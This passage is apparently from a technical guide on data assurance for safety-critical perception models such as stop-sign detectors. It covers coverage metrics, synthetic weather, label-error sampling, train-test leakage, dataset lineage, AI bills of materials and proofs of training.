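where P is the target share of a bin and Q its actual share. A value of 0 means that the two distributions are identical, and they treat 0.5 or more as a failure. The height data scored 1.04.

A second measure, Cramér's V, rated the same data "good". A third, the chi-squared test, was not useful because even tiny differences are statistically significant with nearly two million rows. The team therefore has to choose the measure and its limit before looking at the results. Stefani and colleagues also recommend checking proportions before combinations, since adding data to correct the proportions changes which combinations are present.

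Coverage tables describe images in human terms, but a network may group them differently. The network converts each image into internal numbers, which make up its latent space, or feature space. *Latent Space Class Dispersion* (2025) uses the last hidden layer, just before the output, because the network bases its answer on the information there. In an earlier study, Stefani and colleagues note that covering every input condition doesn't guarantee even coverage of this space.

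Hashemi and colleagues use the feature space to decide which conditions matter. They cluster the images by their internal numbers and check whether most images with a given tag fall into the same cluster. If most night images do, darkness probably affects the model and should be included in the table. They also measure the distance from each image to its 20th nearest neighbour. A long distance indicates a sparsely covered region.

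This is a good way to find missing attributes but a poor pass criterion. *M$^3$-Test* cites an evaluation in which increasing a network's neuron coverage was not associated with finding more defects. Sahu and Carlan created synthetic images to complete the coverage of neuron patterns in a stop-sign recogniser, and its miss rate rose from 3.33% to 98.33%. Such a result means little for road safety unless someone shows that a camera could produce these images.

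### Whether synthetic weather can fill the gaps

Heavy rain and thick fog are rare, dangerous to drive in and hard to schedule, so teams often create them artificially. Fog is the easier of the two to simulate. A pixel's new colour is

J × t + A × (1 − t), with t = e^(−β × d),

where J is the clear colour, A is the colour of the fog, d is the distance and β is the density of the fog. If visibility is 150 metres, β is about 3 ÷ 150 = 0.02 per metre. A sign 80 metres away then keeps only about 20% of its contrast.

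Mohamed and Huang (2026), in *A Data Efficiency Study of Synthetic Fog for Object Detection*, applied this formula to clear images from a public Waymo dataset and trained detectors on up to 270,000 of them. In 440 comparisons, people preferred the new images to those of an older method 93% of the time. But when Mohamed and Huang trained a detector on synthetic fog and then fine-tuned it on real fog with the default settings, the synthetic training made its results on real fog worse. Increasing the learning rate (how much each step changes the weights) tenfold reduced the problem, though the best result was only 0.0117 mAP better than training on real fog alone.

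Varying the fog density helped more than adding data. A dataset with mixed fog densities did about as well as a dataset a third larger with only one density.

Rain is harder because it affects reflections and lighting as well as visibility. *Beyond Clear Skies* (2026) explains that rain streaks drawn over a photo have no physical connection to the scene's geometry or light, and often leave obvious streaks and colour shifts. Generative AI can avoid some of these problems, but *Object detection in adverse weather conditions for autonomous vehicles using Instruct Pix2Pix* (2025) shows examples of hallucinations in generated weather images. If an image generator removes a sign or invents one, the original label becomes wrong.

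Despite these problems, synthetic weather can improve training. *Scalable Evaluation of the Realism of Synthetic Environmental Augmentations in Images* (2026) reviews studies in which training on artificial fog and rain improved results on real fog and rain. It is less clear which images a model needs. *Bridging Clear and Adverse Driving Conditions* (2025) added real images of one weather condition at a time to the training data. Results on a condition usually improved most with images of that condition, but results on fog improved more with images of snow or rain than with images of fog. Among the synthetic images, night and rain were the most useful overall. So even an accurate count of foggy training images doesn't show how well a model will perform in fog.

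Test data needs more caution, because an unrealistic image there can lead directly to a false safety claim. Hashemi and colleagues used synthetic images only for testing. Prompts written by hand for a general image model worked very badly, so they trained a converter on real day and night images from the same dataset, which means the method needs some real night images to start with. Adding the synthetic images made the test sets better at distinguishing models trained on night images from models that weren't. This helps in choosing a model, but it doesn't show how many objects the chosen model will miss on a real night.

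The same limit applies to Hawkins's fog test, in which the selected detector met the required mAP of 0.90 up to a haze level of 0.5. Someone still has to work out how many metres of visibility that level represents and whether artificial haze is as hard for the detector as real fog.

A team that uses synthetic images should count them in a separate column and record the photo each one came from, since 1,000 rainy versions of 50 photos still show only 50 signs. As with branches, the team also needs rainy scenes without a stop sign. It should keep some real images of the condition for comparison. If the detector misses 2% of signs in synthetic heavy rain but 6 out of 50 (12%) in real heavy rain, the synthetic images are too easy, and adding more of them will not make up for the missing real ones.

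## Checking labels and the separation of training and test data

Counting the examples in a dataset does not show whether their labels are right or whether the test data contains the same places. Labelling errors can make a data measure ineffective, and overlap between the training and test data can make a useless measure look successful.

### Random and systematic errors

Suppose a dataset has 10,000 stop signs, 500 of them half hidden, and annotators leave 5% of all signs without a box. If they miss signs at random, about 25 of the half-hidden signs lack a box and 475 have one. The detector trains on some contradictory examples, but correct ones outnumber wrong ones 19 to 1.

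Now suppose the annotators thought they should skip any sign they couldn't fully see, so all 500 mistakes are on half-hidden signs. The overall error rate is still 5%, but training now penalises the detector every time it finds a half-hidden sign. The detector therefore learns the hazardous behaviour of missing these signs, and recording more of them under the same labelling rule makes the problem worse.

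Systematic errors can also come from the equipment. Justo Miro, af Klinteberg and colleagues (2026), in *Correcting and Quantifying Systematic Errors in 3D Box Annotations for Autonomous Driving*, examined boxes that annotators had fitted to laser scans. A scanner typically takes 100 milliseconds to sweep its surroundings, and a car at motorway speed moves 3 metres in that time. Many boxes showed where the car was when the laser hit it rather than at the time recorded for the box. Boxes in two public datasets and one private one were up to 2.5 metres out of place, and the errors were largest for fast-moving objects. Two careful annotators working from the same scan would probably make the same mistake.

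*Smooth bounding box for object detection* (2026) links other errors in drawing boxes to the individual annotator and to fatigue, not to the image, so a check should include work by every annotator.

### Labelling rules as safety requirements

DR3's rule that a box must include the hidden part of a stop sign matters if the car calculates distance from the height of the box. If a sign is 40 metres away and its lower half is hidden, a box around only the visible half would lead the car to estimate 80 metres, far outside SR3's limit. But the rule requires annotators to guess where the hidden edges are, which is fairly easy for a stop sign, because it has a standard shape, but harder for a pedestrian behind a parked car.

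SMIRK's rules also require the "entirety" of the pedestrian, but a script draws each box around the pedestrian's pixels, so someone stepping into view gets a box around the visible part only. A detector trained on data labelled under both rules would learn from contradictory boxes. For an object that is half hidden, a perfect box under one rule can have an IoU of only 0.5 with a perfect box under the other.

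SMIRK's 10% limit on oversizing prevents loose boxes, but even the smallest possible box can be misleading. Borg and colleagues show an image in which a single pixel of the pedestrian, below the visible arm, probably makes the true box much larger. The detector drew a smaller box, which counted as a false detection because its IoU was 0.3. The label came from the simulator and satisfied all of SMIRK's accuracy requirements. A rule that ignored isolated pixels would have produced a more useful box.

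For the stop-sign detector, Hawkins describes training annotators to label partly covered signs individually, then checking a random sample of the boxes. The example gives no sample size. Checking only the boxes would miss any sign that has no box, so inspectors need to search whole images.

### How many labels to inspect

*On Efficient and Statistical Quality Estimation for Data Annotation* (Klie, Haladjian and colleagues, 2024) recommends acceptance sampling, a method from manufacturing. The team inspects a random sample and accepts the batch if the number of errors is at or below a limit set in advance. Each sampling plan in the table has at most a 5% chance of accepting a large batch in which 1% of labels are wrong.

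| Errors allowed | Labels to inspect | Chance of accepting a batch with 0.2% errors |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 299 | 55% |
| 1 | 473 | 76% |
| 2 | 628 | 87% |
| 3 | 773 | 93% |

The first row uses the zero-failure formula from the discussion of coverage. It needs the fewest inspections, but it would reject almost half the batches that are five times better than required. If rejecting a batch is expensive, the larger samples may save money. Klie and colleagues also describe sequential plans, where inspectors check one label at a time and stop as soon as the result is clear. Acceptance sampling can need up to 50% fewer inspections than estimating the error rate with a confidence interval.

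Many dataset projects check their labels much less thoroughly. *Analyzing Dataset Annotation Quality Management in the Wild* (2023) found that only 18% of the reviewed publications that used human annotation reported an error rate, and the median sample size was 200. Even if a sample of 200 contains no errors, it only supports an upper limit of about 1.5% on the error rate.

The formulas assume that errors are independent, but boxes in one image may share a mistake. Klie and colleagues therefore advise sampling images instead of individual boxes. For video, the team should also take only one frame of each sign.

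The limit on label errors has to apply separately to each slice of the data that matters for a hazard. Suppose a dataset has 50,000 signs, 300 of them are more than half hidden, and the only labeling errors are that none of those 300 has a box. The overall error rate is 0.6%, so the dataset would meet a 1% limit even if inspectors checked every image. To be 95% confident that fewer than three labels are wrong in a slice of 300, inspectors would have to check 189 signs and find no errors, so they may as well check all 300.

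Inspectors can't find unlabeled signs by searching the labels. They can instead follow a sign through the rest of the video from a frame where it is clearly visible, or use a map of known signs.

**When errors turn up.** Four errors in a sample of 773 suggest about 260 in the full 50,000, so correcting those four fixes very little. The team should instead:

1. Record whether each label is missing, misplaced or of the wrong class, along with the condition and the annotator.
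2. Look for a shared cause, such as an unclear rule about covered signs.
3. Correct the rule and re-inspect every label that the cause could have affected.
4. Draw a new random sample and apply the plan again.

A team can extend the sample after finding an error, but it has to calculate the limits for such a two-stage plan in advance. Suppose it finds one error in 299 labels, inspects another 174 without finding any, and passes the batch under the plan that allows one error in 473. If it always did this, its chance of accepting a batch with 1% errors would be about 7.6%, not 5%.

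Projects often do not trace labelling errors back to their cause. *Data Annotation Quality Problems in AI-Enabled Perception System Development* (2025) lists this missing feedback loop as a separate error type, because it lets the same mistakes recur in each round of labelling.

### Agreement between annotators

If two people label the same images without seeing each other's work, their disagreements show where a rule is unclear. But the overall percentage of agreement can be misleading. Suppose two annotators decide whether each of 1,000 signs is more than half hidden. They agree on "no" for 950 and "yes" for 10, and each says "yes" to another 20 that the other marks "no". They agree on 96% of the signs, but on only 10 of the 50 that at least one of them considered more than half hidden.

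Cohen's kappa corrects for agreement by chance. Each annotator says "yes" 3% of the time, so chance alone would produce agreement on 0.03² + 0.97² = 94.18% of signs, and

kappa = (0.96 − 0.9418) ÷ (1 − 0.9418) ≈ 0.31,

where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. But even a kappa of 1 doesn't show that the labels are correct. Annotators who all follow the rule "skip signs you can't fully see" will agree perfectly.

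Simpler questions can help annotators correct labels. In *From Label Error Detection to Correction*, Penquitt, Klees and colleagues (2025) replaced "Is the object a pedestrian?" with two questions, which asked whether the object was a real human and what the person was doing. They asked 11 people each question and used the share who gave each answer as a measure of certainty. The cheapest method, which used only the single question, introduced several hundred new errors. Low-quality relabelling added more errors than it removed, so corrections need checking too.

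### Errors in widely used datasets

The same study checked 1,497 images from the KITTI driving dataset, which contained 896 labelled pedestrians, and found 97 pedestrians without labels and 109 badly placed boxes. These counts exclude doubtful cases, very small figures and regions that KITTI marks as "don't care".

*Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete* (Penquitt, Klees and colleagues, 2026) extended the work to four datasets and more kinds of object. The table gives errors as a percentage of the original number of labels. The first figure in each cell covers all objects, and the second covers only clear cases at least 40 pixels tall.

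| Dataset | Missing | Misplaced | Wrong class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cityscapes (street scenes) | 8.4% / 3.6% | 3.8% / 2.1% | 0.1% / 0.1% |
| KITTI (street scenes) | 57.4% / 2.4% | 18.1% / 5.5% | 2.6% / 1.2% |
| COCO (everyday scenes) | 44.1% / 7.3% | 21.0% / 9.5% | 0.7% / 0.3% |
| Pascal VOC (everyday scenes) | 11.6% / 2.4% | 7.0% / 4.1% | 0.2% / 0.1% |

KITTI's 57.4% figure is inflated because it includes objects in the "don't care" regions. But the stricter count, which excludes objects less than 40 pixels tall, can be too lenient for a safety requirement. With a focal length of 1,000 pixels, a 1.7-metre adult is less than 40 pixels tall beyond about 43 metres. If a car must detect pedestrians up to 80 metres away, the stricter count would leave out many of them.

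These omissions seem to affect what detectors learn. Three detectors tuned on KITTI's original labels had average precision between 65% and 79% when tested on those labels, but only about 27% on the corrected ones. Grounding DINO, a general detector not tuned on KITTI, improved from 29% to 39%. The most likely explanation is that the tuned detectors had learned to ignore the same objects as the annotators, but the corrected labels also treat "don't care" regions differently, which probably accounts for part of the drop. The comparison changed only the test labels, so it doesn't show how much retraining on corrected labels would help.

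Software can help find label errors, usually by comparing a detector's output with the existing labels. *AutoVDC* (2025) used vision-language models and identified 39 wrong labels in a KITTI test set, including vans labelled as cars. In Penquitt and colleagues' 2026 comparison, the simplest method performed best. It lists detections that match no label, starting with the most confident. On KITTI it found 62% of the errors, and 57% of the boxes it flagged were real errors. On Cityscapes the figures were 44% and 28%. Such methods are useful for deciding what to inspect first, but Klie and colleagues warn against using them to estimate an error rate, because the flagged items aren't a random sample.

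### When the test data isn't new

Even with correct labels, a test is unreliable if information from the test data reaches the model during training. This is called leakage, and it happens when frames of one video, pictures of one street or scans of one patient are in both the training and test sets.

Splitting video frames at random almost guarantees leakage between the training and test sets. If there are 10 frames of each sign and a random 20% of frames go into the test set, the chance that a test frame has no other frame of the same sign in the training set is 0.2⁹, or about one in two million. In the example, Hawkins doesn't mention grouping the images by sign or by drive before setting some aside for internal testing.

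SMIRK's developers kept the frames of each video together when they separated training from validation images, but both sets contained the same three people and the same kind of plain shape. The developers used the validation images to choose a confidence cut-off that kept false detections at 0.1% per image. On the internal test images, which had new people and shapes, the false detection rate within 80 metres was about four times as high. All eight simulated people follow the same 616 paths, so even SMIRK's verification data contains no new paths.

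*Localization Is All You Evaluate* (Lilja et al., 2023) examines models that map the surrounding road from live camera or laser data. Researchers usually train and test such models on nuScenes, recorded in Boston and Singapore, or Argoverse 2, recorded in six American cities. Both datasets separate training data from test data by time, but the cars drove the same streets repeatedly, so the two sets overlap geographically.

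Lilja and colleagues measured how many test samples lay within 5 metres of a training sample. They then re-split the data by place, keeping similar proportions of districts and, for nuScenes, of weather and times of day. In another experiment, they trained and tested in separate cities or districts. The table shows the results for MapTRv2, the best camera-based method on nuScenes, as mean average precision on a scale of 0 to 100.

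| Dataset | Test samples near a training sample | Original split | Split by place | Separate cities or districts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| nuScenes | 85.5% | 72.7 | 26.2 | 21.4 |
| Argoverse 2 | 41.9% | 65.3 | 55.2 | 45.5 |

Splitting the training and test data by place reduced the scores of all the vector-based methods, which draw the map as lines, by an average of more than 35 points on nuScenes and 12 on Argoverse 2. One model trained on the original nuScenes split drew road edges correctly even where no camera could see them, apparently by matching the images to a place whose map it had memorised.

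The study also shows how leakage can lead a team to greatly overestimate the benefit of a data measure. Lilja and colleagues trained MapTRv2 on four times as many nuScenes samples, taken from the same drives. Its score rose by up to 24.9 points on the original split, but by at most 0.7 on the split by place.

Scores from two different test sets are hard to compare because one set may be harder. Poh, Rösch and Stiller (2026) avoided this problem in *Don't Test Where You Trained*, a study of models that plan a car's path. In the NAVSIMv1 benchmark, 89.6% of test scenes lie within 4 metres of a training scene. The researchers trained models on either the benchmark's original split or one divided by place, then tested both versions on the same 7,941 scenes, which neither had seen.

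The three models that use sensors scored 3.4 to 6.1 points lower (out of 100) when trained on the split by place. A model with no view of the road, which can't recognise a place, scored 1.5 points lower. DiffusionDrive had the largest drop. Its score fell by 6.9 points where a drive in the original training data had passed the same spot and by 0.7 points elsewhere. Its share of complete failures rose from 5.4% to 10.6%.

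Löwens and colleagues had earlier reached the opposite conclusion. They removed Pittsburgh from the training data of the planner DrivoR and found no drop in its score on a benchmark that partly uses artificially re-rendered scenes. Poh and colleagues repeated the experiment on recorded scenes with two other planners, which lost about 11 points in Pittsburgh and less than one elsewhere. They did not test whether the effect persists in re-rendered scenes.

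Stop signs don't move, so a sign detector could also learn to recognise a particular corner. If a team records 300 covered signs for training on the same streets as its test data, the detector may score better partly because it has learned those streets.

### How to test for leakage

The first check compares grouping keys, which identify the drive, the physical sign, the person or the original photo behind a synthetic image. No key may appear in both the training and test data. If two drives pass the same sign, both must therefore go in the same set, and in a small city shared signs can link almost every drive. It is then easier to split the data by region, cutting drives where they cross a boundary.

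To check for location overlap, software calculates the distance from each test image to the nearest training image. The 5-metre limit can demonstrate overlap but is too short to rule it out, because two images taken up to 80 metres apart on the same approach can show the same stop sign. *The Road Ahead in Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes a dataset in which training and validation scenes are at least 50 metres from test scenes and 40 metres from each other. Comparing the positions of the signs themselves would be safer for the stop-sign detector.

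A near-duplicate search can find copies whose location data is missing or wrong. Perceptual hashing, for example, converts each image into a short code that barely changes if someone resizes or brightens the image. Hashing will usually miss the same corner photographed from another lane or in another season.

These checks should include any data used to train the model's starting weights. If the truck network that supplied the stop-sign detector's starting weights was trained on images of the same German roads, there would be leakage between training and test data even if the developers split their own dataset perfectly.

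Finally, the team can compare test results from places near the training locations with results from places farther away. If the detector finds 97% of covered signs on familiar streets and 85% on new ones, leakage is a likely reason, but the new streets may also be harder. To help distinguish these explanations, the team can train a second model on a different split and test it in the same places, as Poh and colleagues did.

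### When a model makes the labels

Abbaspour and colleagues describe pipelines in which one model labels recordings used to train another, and people verify the complex scenes. This saves a great deal of work, but people who only accept or reject the boxes the model proposes will miss any object it did not box.

If the labelling model misses 30 of 100 half-hidden signs, those 30 become background in the training data. If the same model also labels the test data, a detector that misses the same signs can score 100%, while a better detector that finds all 100 will appear to make 30 false detections. Using different streets for training and testing doesn't help, because the labels in both sets omit the same kind of sign.

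Penquitt and colleagues' 2025 study gives an idea of how large such a gap can be. One detector's proposed boxes could reveal at most 186 of the 330 missing or badly placed pedestrian labels in KITTI, and another's could reveal at most 260. When no minimum size was set, up to 66% of the errors were missed.

Annotators may accept a wrong suggestion. In a 2026 study, showing annotators a suggested class raised that class's average share of the answers by 16.8 percentage points for kitchen objects in COCO and by 7 points in Pascal VOC, but not in KITTI. The suggestions came from earlier annotators, so suggestions from a model could have a different effect.

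The team should therefore have people label a random sample of each hazardous slice from scratch, without seeing the model's boxes. Comparing the two sets of labels shows what the model missed and gives a rough estimate of what both missed. If the model finds 72 signs, a person finds 81 and 65 are on both lists, the estimated total is

72 × 81 ÷ 65 ≈ 90,

while the two lists together contain 88. This assumes that the model and the person miss signs independently. If another 10 signs are so well hidden that neither can find them, the estimate will still be 90. Finding those takes another source of information, such as a laser scan, a map of the signs or a frame taken from closer up.

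## Showing that the model was trained on the data that was checked

Counts, label inspections and leakage checks all examine a stored dataset, so they don't show which data the developers used to train the model. Suppose a team corrects the boxes around half-hidden stop signs, saves the result as version 7 of the dataset and checks it thoroughly, but a line in the training settings still points to version 6. Training runs normally, and the team has a good report on a version of the dataset that it didn't use to train the model.

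To rule this out, the team needs lineage, a record of which data, code and settings produced the model. *Attesting LLM Pipelines* (Tan, Singer and Anagnostopoulos, 2026) lists what such a record should contain: the identity of each dataset, the sampling policy, the training scripts, the software environment, the main settings and random seeds, the type of processor, and the identity of the output files. The list is meant for language models but suits a sign detector equally well.

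### From the dataset to the model file

Files are usually identified by a hash, a short code that software calculates from the file's contents. With the common method SHA-256, the code has 256 bits however large the file is, and changing a single pixel in an image gives a different code. The method is designed to make it infeasible to construct two files with the same code.

The team identifies a whole dataset by hashing every image and label file, listing the hashes in a manifest, and hashing the manifest. If the manifest's hash changes, comparing the old and new manifests shows which files differ. A folder name like "signs_final_v7" is a much weaker identifier because anyone can change the files without changing the name.

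*Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (2026) describes systems that hash each part of the dataset, the preparation scripts, the settings and the trained weights, then combine the hashes into one code and store it in a ledger that nobody can edit undetected. If any of these files changes later, recomputing the code gives a result that doesn't match the stored one.

| Link | What to record | What it shows | What it leaves open |
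|---|---|---|---|
| Dataset version | Hash of the manifest for each split | These are the files the team checked | Whether anyone trained on them |
| Pipeline | Code version, settings, hash of the output | Which filters and sampling rules the team chose | Whether the run used them |
| Training run | Starting weights, seeds, environment, log of the examples used | Which examples reached the model | Whether the log is honest |
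| Model file | Hash of the weights, written by the training program | This file came from this run | Whether the car contains the same file |

The training run is the step teams most easily leave out when they document how the data and model are connected. A document that lists a dataset's hash next to a model's hash doesn't show that the model was trained on that dataset, since someone could have typed in both. The training program should calculate the dataset's hash as it reads the files and record it with the model's hash when training finishes. In the example above, the record would then contain the hash of version 6, and comparing it with the hash of the checked version would reveal the mistake.

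The chain also has to include the model that runs in the vehicle. Developers often compress a model to fit the vehicle's computer, which produces a new file with a new hash, so they need to record the compression as another step in the chain.

Any change to the dataset after the check, even a sensible one, creates a new version. Rabe (2026), in *Bidirectional Traceability between Datasets and ODDs*, proposes linking every scenario in the ODD to the data points that show it, then pruning the data that no scenario needs. The links would be very useful because they would let a team trace a hazardous condition to individual files, but the old coverage table would no longer describe the pruned dataset. Rabe finds that no systematic method for tracing in both directions exists yet, and that dataset management gets much less research than training and testing.

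### Which split does the evidence describe?

Proportions that are correct for a whole dataset can be wrong for the part used to train the model. For SMIRK, Borg and colleagues report that the "entire" dataset has 12.5% children, 50% men and 37.5% women, since one child, four men and three women each appear in the same number of scenarios. The proportions in the three separate sets differ from these.

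| Pedestrians | Whole dataset | Development | Internal test | Verification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Children | 12.5% | 0% | 0% | 33.3% |
| Men | 50% | 66.7% | 50% | 33.3% |
| Women | 37.5% | 33.3% | 50% | 33.3% |

None of the three sets has the published proportions.

Borg and colleagues had good reason to use different figures for training and testing, because the images varied so little that a test on familiar figures would reveal little about unfamiliar ones. The separation also usefully showed that the component, with its safety cage, found 99.4% of the children within 80 metres, although the developers had trained it only on adults.

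So the missing child did little harm in the simulator, but somebody could still quote "12.5% children" in a safety argument about the training data. Borg and colleagues don't make that claim, and elsewhere they say which split a figure describes, for example when they report that about 2% of the development images contain no pedestrian.

Every figure about a dataset should therefore come with the split, version and pipeline stage it refers to. Even "development data" isn't quite precise enough, since SMIRK's developers set aside about a fifth of theirs for validation.

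### What the model actually sees

The files in the training split can still differ from the effective training data, which is what the model sees after filtering, resampling and augmentation. Suppose 2% of the stored images show heavy rain, and the sampler shows each of them five times as often as the others. Their share of what the model sees is

(0.02 × 5) ÷ (0.02 × 5 + 0.98) ≈ 9.3%.

Now suppose a filter first removes 60% of the rain images and none of the others. The share falls to

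(0.02 × 0.4 × 5) ÷ (0.02 × 0.4 × 5 + 0.98) ≈ 3.9%.

Three people on the same project could therefore report 2% by counting the stored files, 9.3% by reading the sampler's settings, and 3.9% by measuring what reached the model.

The share also doesn't show how varied the images are. For example, a dataset might have 10,000 images, of which 200 show heavy rain, and 80 of those might survive the filter. If the model sees each of the 80 images 50 times over ten passes through the data, it sees heavy rain 4,000 times in total. A requirement for a certain number of different heavy-rain images has to use the count of 80, while a requirement about how much weight heavy rain gets in training can use the 4,000.

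Hawkins's developers discard, add and blend images, so a count of the original collection doesn't describe the data the detector was trained on. Hawkins requires a development log with the reason for each decision. That log would explain why the developers undersampled speed-limit signs, but an assessor would also need to know which images remained.

The best place to find out is the data loader, the program that assembles each batch and hands it to the model. It is the last point at which an image still has an identity. For each example, the loader should log:

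- the hashes of the original image and its label
- the batch and the pass through the data
- any augmentation, with its settings
- any part of the image that the loss calculation ignores

The team can then match this log to the condition tags and count the images the model was trained on in each condition. This also reveals images that the loader skipped without an error message, for example because the file was damaged.

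The log takes little storage. SMIRK's developers trained on roughly 111,000 images for ten passes. Logging a 32-byte SHA-256 hash for every image on every pass would take about 36 megabytes, compared with about 185 gigabytes for the project's images and annotations. Labels and augmentation settings would add a negligible amount.

Loaders often prepare batches in advance, so the program should write the log entries for a batch when the model uses it. If training crashes and someone resumes it, the log has to continue and record the dataset version again, because the files may have changed. The number of entries should equal the total size of all the batches.

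Software can then compare the log with the manifest of the checked dataset. This comparison finds any images that were used in training without being checked, which may include test images, as well as checked images that were not used in training. If a measure requires 300 covered signs, the team should count only those in images listed in both the log and the manifest.

### Weights that came from another model

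A log of this kind begins with the project's own training, so it doesn't cover the truck data used to train the stop-sign detector's starting weights. In Hawkins's example, the developers considered the two driving scenarios similar enough to reuse the weights without compromising the safety requirements, but the example doesn't include a measurement to support that judgement.

The five data requirements, DR1 to DR5, never applied to the truck's data. For instance, its annotators may have drawn boxes around only the visible part of each sign, which DR3 forbids. The developers can therefore claim that they trained the detector on a particular checked dataset, starting from a particular file of weights, but not that it learned only from data that meets their requirements.

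SMIRK avoids the problem because Borg and colleagues trained its pedestrian detector without any pretrained weights, so the detector learned only from their published data. Many projects can't do this, since training from scratch usually takes more images and computing.

A team that uses pretrained weights can still record the file's hash, identify the supplier and keep any documentation the supplier provides about the original data. Tests of the finished detector may reveal inherited faults. But the weights don't contain a list of the images used to train them, so if the supplier has no records, the team can't reconstruct the original dataset or prove that something was absent from it.

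Records of training data are often missing. Erfan, Ryan and Rahman (2026), in *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness in Hugging Face*, examined 97,940 models with more than 100 downloads each on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models. They used a tool to turn each model's public documentation into a structured inventory. Only 39% of the inventories named any dataset. Nearly all had something in the description field, but only 211 had a meaningful description. Some developers may document their data in a form that the tool couldn't read, but somebody choosing a starting model would face the same difficulty.

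Starting weights also give a developer an easy way to cheat. *Reclaiming the Digital Commons* (2023) points out that a developer could train on private data first and on approved data afterwards. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (2023) describes the extreme case, in which a developer could present the finished weights as the starting weights and invent a training record. An assessor therefore has to know where the starting weights came from, either because they are random numbers generated from an agreed seed or because someone other than the developer recorded the file beforehand.

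Researchers can sometimes test whether one model descends from another. *Attesting Model Lineage by Consisted Knowledge Evolution with Fine-Tuning Trajectory* (2026) does this from certified starting weights, but notes that even a trusted authority may be unable to guarantee that a submitted dataset is the exact one the developer used.

### Statements, inventories and attestations

How much evidence a team needs depends on whether it is worried about mistakes or deceit. An honest team can train on the wrong version of the dataset, and a supplier with a deadline might knowingly skip an expensive data measure and report that it was done.

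The simplest evidence is a signed statement that the team trained the model on the checked data. It takes almost no effort to produce and makes somebody accountable, but it is only as reliable as the signer's knowledge. In the example with versions 6 and 7, an honest engineer would have signed the statement even though it was false.

A bill of materials is more specific. Manufacturers have long used the term for a list of a product's parts, and software companies now make similar lists of the components in their programs. *Building an Open AIBOM Standard in the Wild* (2025) names SPDX and CycloneDX as two of the dominant formats for software. Both are formal standards and now have fields for models and datasets. *Operationalising Artificial Intelligence Bills of Materials (AIBOMs) for Verifiable AI Provenance* (2026) recommends including identifiers and cryptographic links to the datasets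 instead of the data itself, which helps a supplier that can't share its images.

A list filled in by hand is just a signed statement in a better format, but one filled in by the training program can reveal an honest mistake. A dishonest supplier that controls the program can still falsify either one.

A build attestation is a signed record of one step, with hashes of its inputs and outputs. Tan and colleagues suggest recording attestations in the in-toto format and signing them with the Sigstore service. A gate would then block or quarantine any model without sufficient evidence. In their position paper, they plan an evaluation but do not report one.

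*AIBoMGen* (Vandendriessche, Thijsman and colleagues, 2026) presents a working prototype of a platform that runs the training itself. The developer submits a dataset, a model and settings but can't run any code on the platform. The platform hashes everything, then signs a bill of materials in CycloneDX format together with an in-toto attestation. This took about 0.4 seconds per job, whether training took 13 seconds or nearly four minutes. In tests, the platform reliably detected unauthorised changes to the files.

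But the platform supports only certain classification and regression tasks in one framework, TensorFlow, so SMIRK's developers couldn't have used it to train their detector. Users also have to trust whoever operates the platform and holds its signing key. Vandendriessche and colleagues acknowledge that the platform accepts biased or deliberately harmful data if its format is valid. For example, if every half-hidden sign lacks a box, the platform will still attest that the model was trained on those labels.

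Some processors can isolate a program and sign a report on what ran, which can reduce the need to trust an operator. *Enabling Verifiable Output Lineage for Virtualized ML Workload Execution* (2026) uses such processors to link the inputs and outputs of machine learning programs on rented computers. Vandendriessche and colleagues object that such systems tie users to particular hardware and assume near-perfect isolation, although attackers have repeatedly found ways to extract information from these processors.

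### Training the model again

An assessor who has the data, code and starting weights can repeat the training and compare the result with the model. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* calls this the brute-force solution and looks for methods that need less computation, since repeating the training of a large language model takes far too much. But SMIRK's detector is small, with about 7.5 million weights in a 14-megabyte file, so an assessor may find brute force quite reasonable.

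It is difficult to produce exactly the same model twice, even from the same data. Computers round the results of arithmetic, so a sum can change slightly when parallel processors add the same numbers in a different order. These differences can grow over thousands of training steps. An exact match requires the same random seeds, data order and software, settings that force a fixed order of calculation, and usually the same kind of hardware.

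If the weights match exactly, there is little doubt that the model was trained on the checked data. If they almost match, the assessor has to decide whether rounding or different data caused the difference. The team can prepare by training the model twice, measuring how much the weights differ, and agreeing on a tolerance before the assessor starts. If training on 300 covered signs changes the weights by less than that tolerance, retraining can't show that the team used them.

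### Proofs of training data

Researchers have been looking for ways to check a training run without repeating all of it. A model temporarily fits the examples it has just seen unusually well, and statistical methods use this as a clue to which data a developer used and in roughly what order. According to *Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026), these methods can't reliably detect undeclared data that a developer added to the declared data.

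For every training step, Liu and Sharma's own method stores a hash of the batch, a compact fingerprint of the weights before and after, and a hash of the optimiser's state (the running values that guide the next change to the weights). Each signed record depends on the previous one, so nobody can remove a step without breaking the chain. The system also repeats a random 1% of the steps to check that the recorded data produces the recorded change.

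If these repeats were the only protection, a developer who falsified k steps would go undetected with probability 0.99ᵏ, which is about 90% for 10 steps and 5% for 300. A supplier that claimed to train on 300 covered signs but left them out of all ten passes might have to falsify as many as 3,000 steps, and would almost certainly be caught. Leaving out one sign would probably go unnoticed, but one missing sign hardly matters for a data measure.

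The method increased training time by at most 19% for a language model with 2 billion weights, which makes it the most practical proof so far. It requires that the verifier has the full starting state and that the developer cannot forge or modify the small program that signs the records. Liu and Sharma treat the second requirement as an engineering assumption. They tested the method only on language models.

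Zero-knowledge proofs rely less on such assumptions. They let someone prove that a calculation gave a certain result without revealing the inputs. *ZKBoost* (2026) applies them to models built from decision trees. Under its definition, a proof of training must show that the developer knows a dataset matching a published commitment (a code that fixes the data without revealing it) and that the declared training method turns that dataset into the model.

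*Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) shows how this could work for a neural network. The developer commits to the dataset and the starting weights. A shared random seed can determine each batch, so the verifier can work out which examples belong in it. The developer then proves that each update follows from its batch and the previous weights, and combines these proofs into one. Because the proof also covers the sampling, it gives evidence about which examples were used in training, not only which files were stored.

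Proving time is still a serious obstacle. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) cites a system that needs about 15 minutes to prove one update of the image classifier VGG-11. SMIRK's training took about 139,000 updates, so the proof would take about four years at that speed. Liu and Sharma cite another system that needs less than a second per update for 10 million weights, which would shorten the proof to less than 39 hours. Neither figure comes from a detector like SMIRK's, so both totals are only rough, but they show how much the proving time depends on the method and the network.

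The name "proof of training" can also mislead. Liang and colleagues avoid most of the computation by proving how well a finished model scores on examples that an auditor chooses after the developer has fixed the weights. This is useful, but it does not show which data the developer trained on. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) also distinguishes between proving every update and proving a property of the result. An assessor should read the exact claim before accepting such a proof as evidence of a data measure.

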